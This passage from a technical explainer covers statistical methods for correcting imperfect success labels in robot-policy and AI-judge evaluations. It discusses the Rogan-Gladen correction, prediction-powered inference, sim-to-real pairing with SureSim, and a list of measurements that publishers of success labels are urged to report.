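$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{reported} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the cup data's reported rate of 81.5%, sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.50, this is 0.315 divided by 0.45, or exactly 70%.

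If the auditor sampled by label, the sensitivity and specificity have to come from weighted counts. In the audit above, the auditor found 182 true successes, of which 163 had been labelled correctly, and 118 true failures, of which 81 had been labelled correctly. Unweighted, these counts give a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.69, and the "corrected" success rate is 86%, which is further from the true rate than the originally labelled rate was. This happens because the auditor checked more than half of the labelled failures but only a quarter of the labelled successes. Scaling each labelled group up to its full size gives a sensitivity close to 0.95 and a specificity close to 0.50.

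The denominator is Youden's index, $J$, from the previous section. When $J$ is small, the correction magnifies every error in its inputs. The cup label's $J$ is 0.45, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of 2.2 points in the corrected rate.

Correcting a reported success rate with error rates measured on an earlier policy can give a worse estimate than ignoring the label. Suppose an auditor estimates sensitivity from 150 true successes and specificity from 150 true failures, all produced by the earlier policy, and then uses them to correct the reported rate for 1,000 episodes from a new policy. Even if the error rates haven't changed, the margin of error is about 9.3 points. Checking 300 of the new policy's episodes and ignoring the label would give a margin of 5.2 points.

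*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when the correction is worthwhile. For a judge that recognises successes and failures equally well and can score an unlimited number of episodes, sensitivity and specificity must both exceed about 0.85. Below that, using the same number of human checks to estimate the success rate directly gives a narrower margin of error. None of the seven judges tested in the paper on a benchmark of chatbot answers met the paper's condition. The best judge in *FailBench* had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, which suggests it would usually fall short too.

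The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one product catalogue was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in a batch of agent conversations where human review had confirmed 23, so the formula had nothing to correct.

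### When the error rates change

The more serious problem is a change of policy. Suppose a new policy places the cup in only 50% of attempts, but most of its failures are near misses that fool the label, so the specificity drops from 0.50 to 0.30. The reported success rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.825$$

The new policy seems slightly better than the old one, although its true success rate is 20 points lower. The correction doesn't reveal this drop because it uses the old specificity of 0.50, which gives an estimated true rate of 72%.

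*PROVE* shows how badly this can go with real benchmark code. The sensitivity of 0.63 and specificity of 0.78 given earlier come from one policy, for which the simulator's built-in checks counted 45.8% of episodes as successes and people counted 57.9%. Lyu and colleagues then ran four other policies from the same starting scenes. The last column below applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to those four policies, using the first policy's error rates.

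| Policy | Built-in checks | *PROVE*'s judge | Built-in checks, "corrected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.1% | 41.1% | 76% |
| RLDX-1 | 70.0% | 40.1% | 118% |
| PRTS | 66.1% | 43.9% | 108% |
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.8% | 46.3% | 159% |

The correction moves every rate in the wrong direction and puts three of them above 100%. The judge's figures are also estimates, but the blind review mostly supported them. Rates above 100% are a clear sign that the correction has failed, but some published procedures would hide this sign by cutting corrected values off at 0 or 100%.

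Comparisons between policies are especially error-prone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When the Rogan-Gladen correction used one set of error rates for both models, it put Gemma behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

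Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, with intervals, along with the difference in $J$ between any two models being compared. If that difference is clearly not zero, the same correction can't be used for both models. Checking this requires labelled episodes from both, so sharing a correction avoids much less labelling than expected.

### Prediction-powered inference

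A safer method checks a random sample of the episodes whose success rate is in question. Prediction-powered inference starts from the reported rate for all episodes and subtracts the average error in the checked sample:

$$\hat\theta = \bar L_{\text{all}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(L_j - Y_j)$$

Here $L$ is 1 for a labelled success and 0 for a labelled failure, $Y$ is the reference outcome on the same scale, and $m$ is the number of checked episodes. Suppose we check 300 random episodes from the cup data and find 45 false successes and 10 false failures. The labels therefore overstate successes by 35 in 300, or 11.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from the labelled success rate of 81.5% gives an estimated true rate of 69.8%.

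The margin of error depends on how much the label's errors vary from episode to episode, so a label that is nearly always right needs few checks. PPI++, a refined version, also adjusts the weight given to the labels. A weight of 0 means the labels are not used, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The best weight for the cup data is about 0.63. The table shows margins for the cup label and for a better label, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, using the 1,000 episodes with 300 checks.

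| Use of the 300 checks | Cup label | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring the label | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 labelled successes, 100 labelled failures | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Random, prediction-powered | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Random, PPI++ | 3.7 | 2.0 |

With the better label, matching these margins without using it would take more than 600 checks.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference (PPI) has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, provided the checked episodes are a random sample of those being evaluated. In Fiedler's biology comparison, only PPI++ found Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points, roughly three times the true lead.

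Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction for cases where the checked episodes come from outside the dataset being audited. Their argument is correct if the label's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The weak policy from the first section succeeds in 10% of attempts, but 54.5% are labeled as successes. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates recovers the true 10%, while subtracting the old average error of 11.5 points gives 43%. Both methods fail on the new policy with more near misses, where the true rate is 50% but the correction gives 72% and subtraction gives 71%.

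Policies tend to fail in different ways, so assuming constant error rates is risky in robotics. An auditor who can check even a modest random sample from each new policy should use prediction-powered inference. The Rogan-Gladen correction is a fallback for when new checks are impossible, and its result should carry a warning that the error rates haven't been tested on the new policy.

### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

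The same method can reduce the number of trials on physical robots. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers often compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials. A 70% success rate over 25 trials has a margin of error of about 18 points, even if every label is correct.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The method uses simulated results in place of self-reported labels. The team runs many simulated trials, then repeats a random selection of them on the real robot with matching objects and positions. To correct the simulator's bias, they average the paired differences (real score minus simulated score) and add the result to the average simulated score.

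They tested it by having robot arms pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A grasp without a successful placement earned partial credit. They paired each real trial with the average of 20 simulated trials whose starting positions were slightly shifted, and used the same random seed in both settings to make the results more comparable. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required over 25% more real trials.

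For a second policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and SureSim had no advantage. Even unlimited simulations wouldn't have helped, because the uncertainty came from the differences between the real and simulated scores in each pair. A team should therefore run a few pairs first and build the large simulation only if these differences vary less than the real scores do.

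The guarantee also requires the real and simulated trials to represent the same range of objects. Badithela and colleagues drew the extra simulated objects from a separate library, because there is no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models. They removed objects that had no real counterpart, but the real and simulated ranges still match only approximately.

Wan and colleagues point out another limit, which is that Badithela and colleagues evaluated fixed policies. Retraining changes how a policy behaves, so a retrained policy would need a new correction calculated from new pairs. For the same reason, an audit of success labels from one version of a policy is not evidence about the labels from the next.

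### Cost, credibility and what to publish

Wan and colleagues argue that sources of judgment about robots involve a trade-off between availability and credibility. Availability covers the resources a verdict requires, how early in an episode it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can learn about the task from a high score. Human verdicts are the most credible but the least available. Signals that a policy already computes, such as its own confidence, are readily available but may only show that the situation looked familiar. None of the methods in their survey combines high availability with high credibility.

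*PROVE* illustrates the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The full method takes about 10 seconds per episode and matches human judgments 96.8% of the time. A faster version takes 0.27 seconds and matches them 91.2% of the time. It accepts about as many failures as the full method but rejects 10.7% of successes, up from 1.2%. Losing those extra successes may be acceptable when filtering a large dataset.

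The trade-off usually holds, but not always. The built-in checks in *PROVE*'s kitchen benchmark are easy to run and read the simulator's exact state, but they agreed with people on only 69.1% of episodes, fewer than either version of the judge. An auditor therefore still has to measure how accurate the particular source is. It is sensible to score every episode with a source that is easy to run and a random sample with a more credible one, as in the methods above.

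Wan and colleagues propose nine measurements that anyone who publishes a source of success labels should report. The first six concern labels used to select data or rank policies, and the last three concern scores used to train a policy or control it while it runs.

| Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Number of independent episodes | The count behind every success rate, for each condition |
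| Error rate by type | False successes and false failures separately, with the number of labels behind each |
| Type of episode | Whether a person, a script or the policy under evaluation produced it |
| Agreement with people | The agreement rate and number of labels, plus agreement between two annotators |
| Calibration | For each range of scores, the difference between the score and the actual success rate |
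| Transfer to other robots | The error on a robot not used in training, minus the error on those that were |
| Gain that transfers | The share of a policy's improvement that other judges confirm |
| Error over training | The error on episodes from the policy before and after training |
| False successes under search | Failures that a deliberate search finds the source accepting |

Separate error rates matter because overall agreement can hide large changes in them. When Lyu and colleagues raised the fast judge's threshold for success from 0.3 to 0.7, its agreement with people fell only from 90.2% to 88.4%. The share of failures it accepted fell from 15.0% to 4.4%, while the share of successes it rejected rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. Someone building a training set might prefer the higher threshold, but it would make a good policy look worse.

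Measuring the "gain that transfers" requires judges that played no part in training. If success rises from 20% to 60% according to the training judge, but only from 20% to 30% according to the other judges, a quarter of the gain transfers. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing both gains as well as their ratio, which becomes unstable when the training judge's gain is small. Measuring the error before and after training also shows whether the check has become less accurate. In the made-up self-training example, auditing only the first policy would have missed how much worse the check became.

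The first four measurements are the most useful for auditing a finished dataset. Calibration applies only if the dataset stores a score as well as the label. The list leaves out the written success criterion, the share of episodes that reviewers could not judge, and the two-by-two counts for each task. The publisher could add all three in a short table next to the download.
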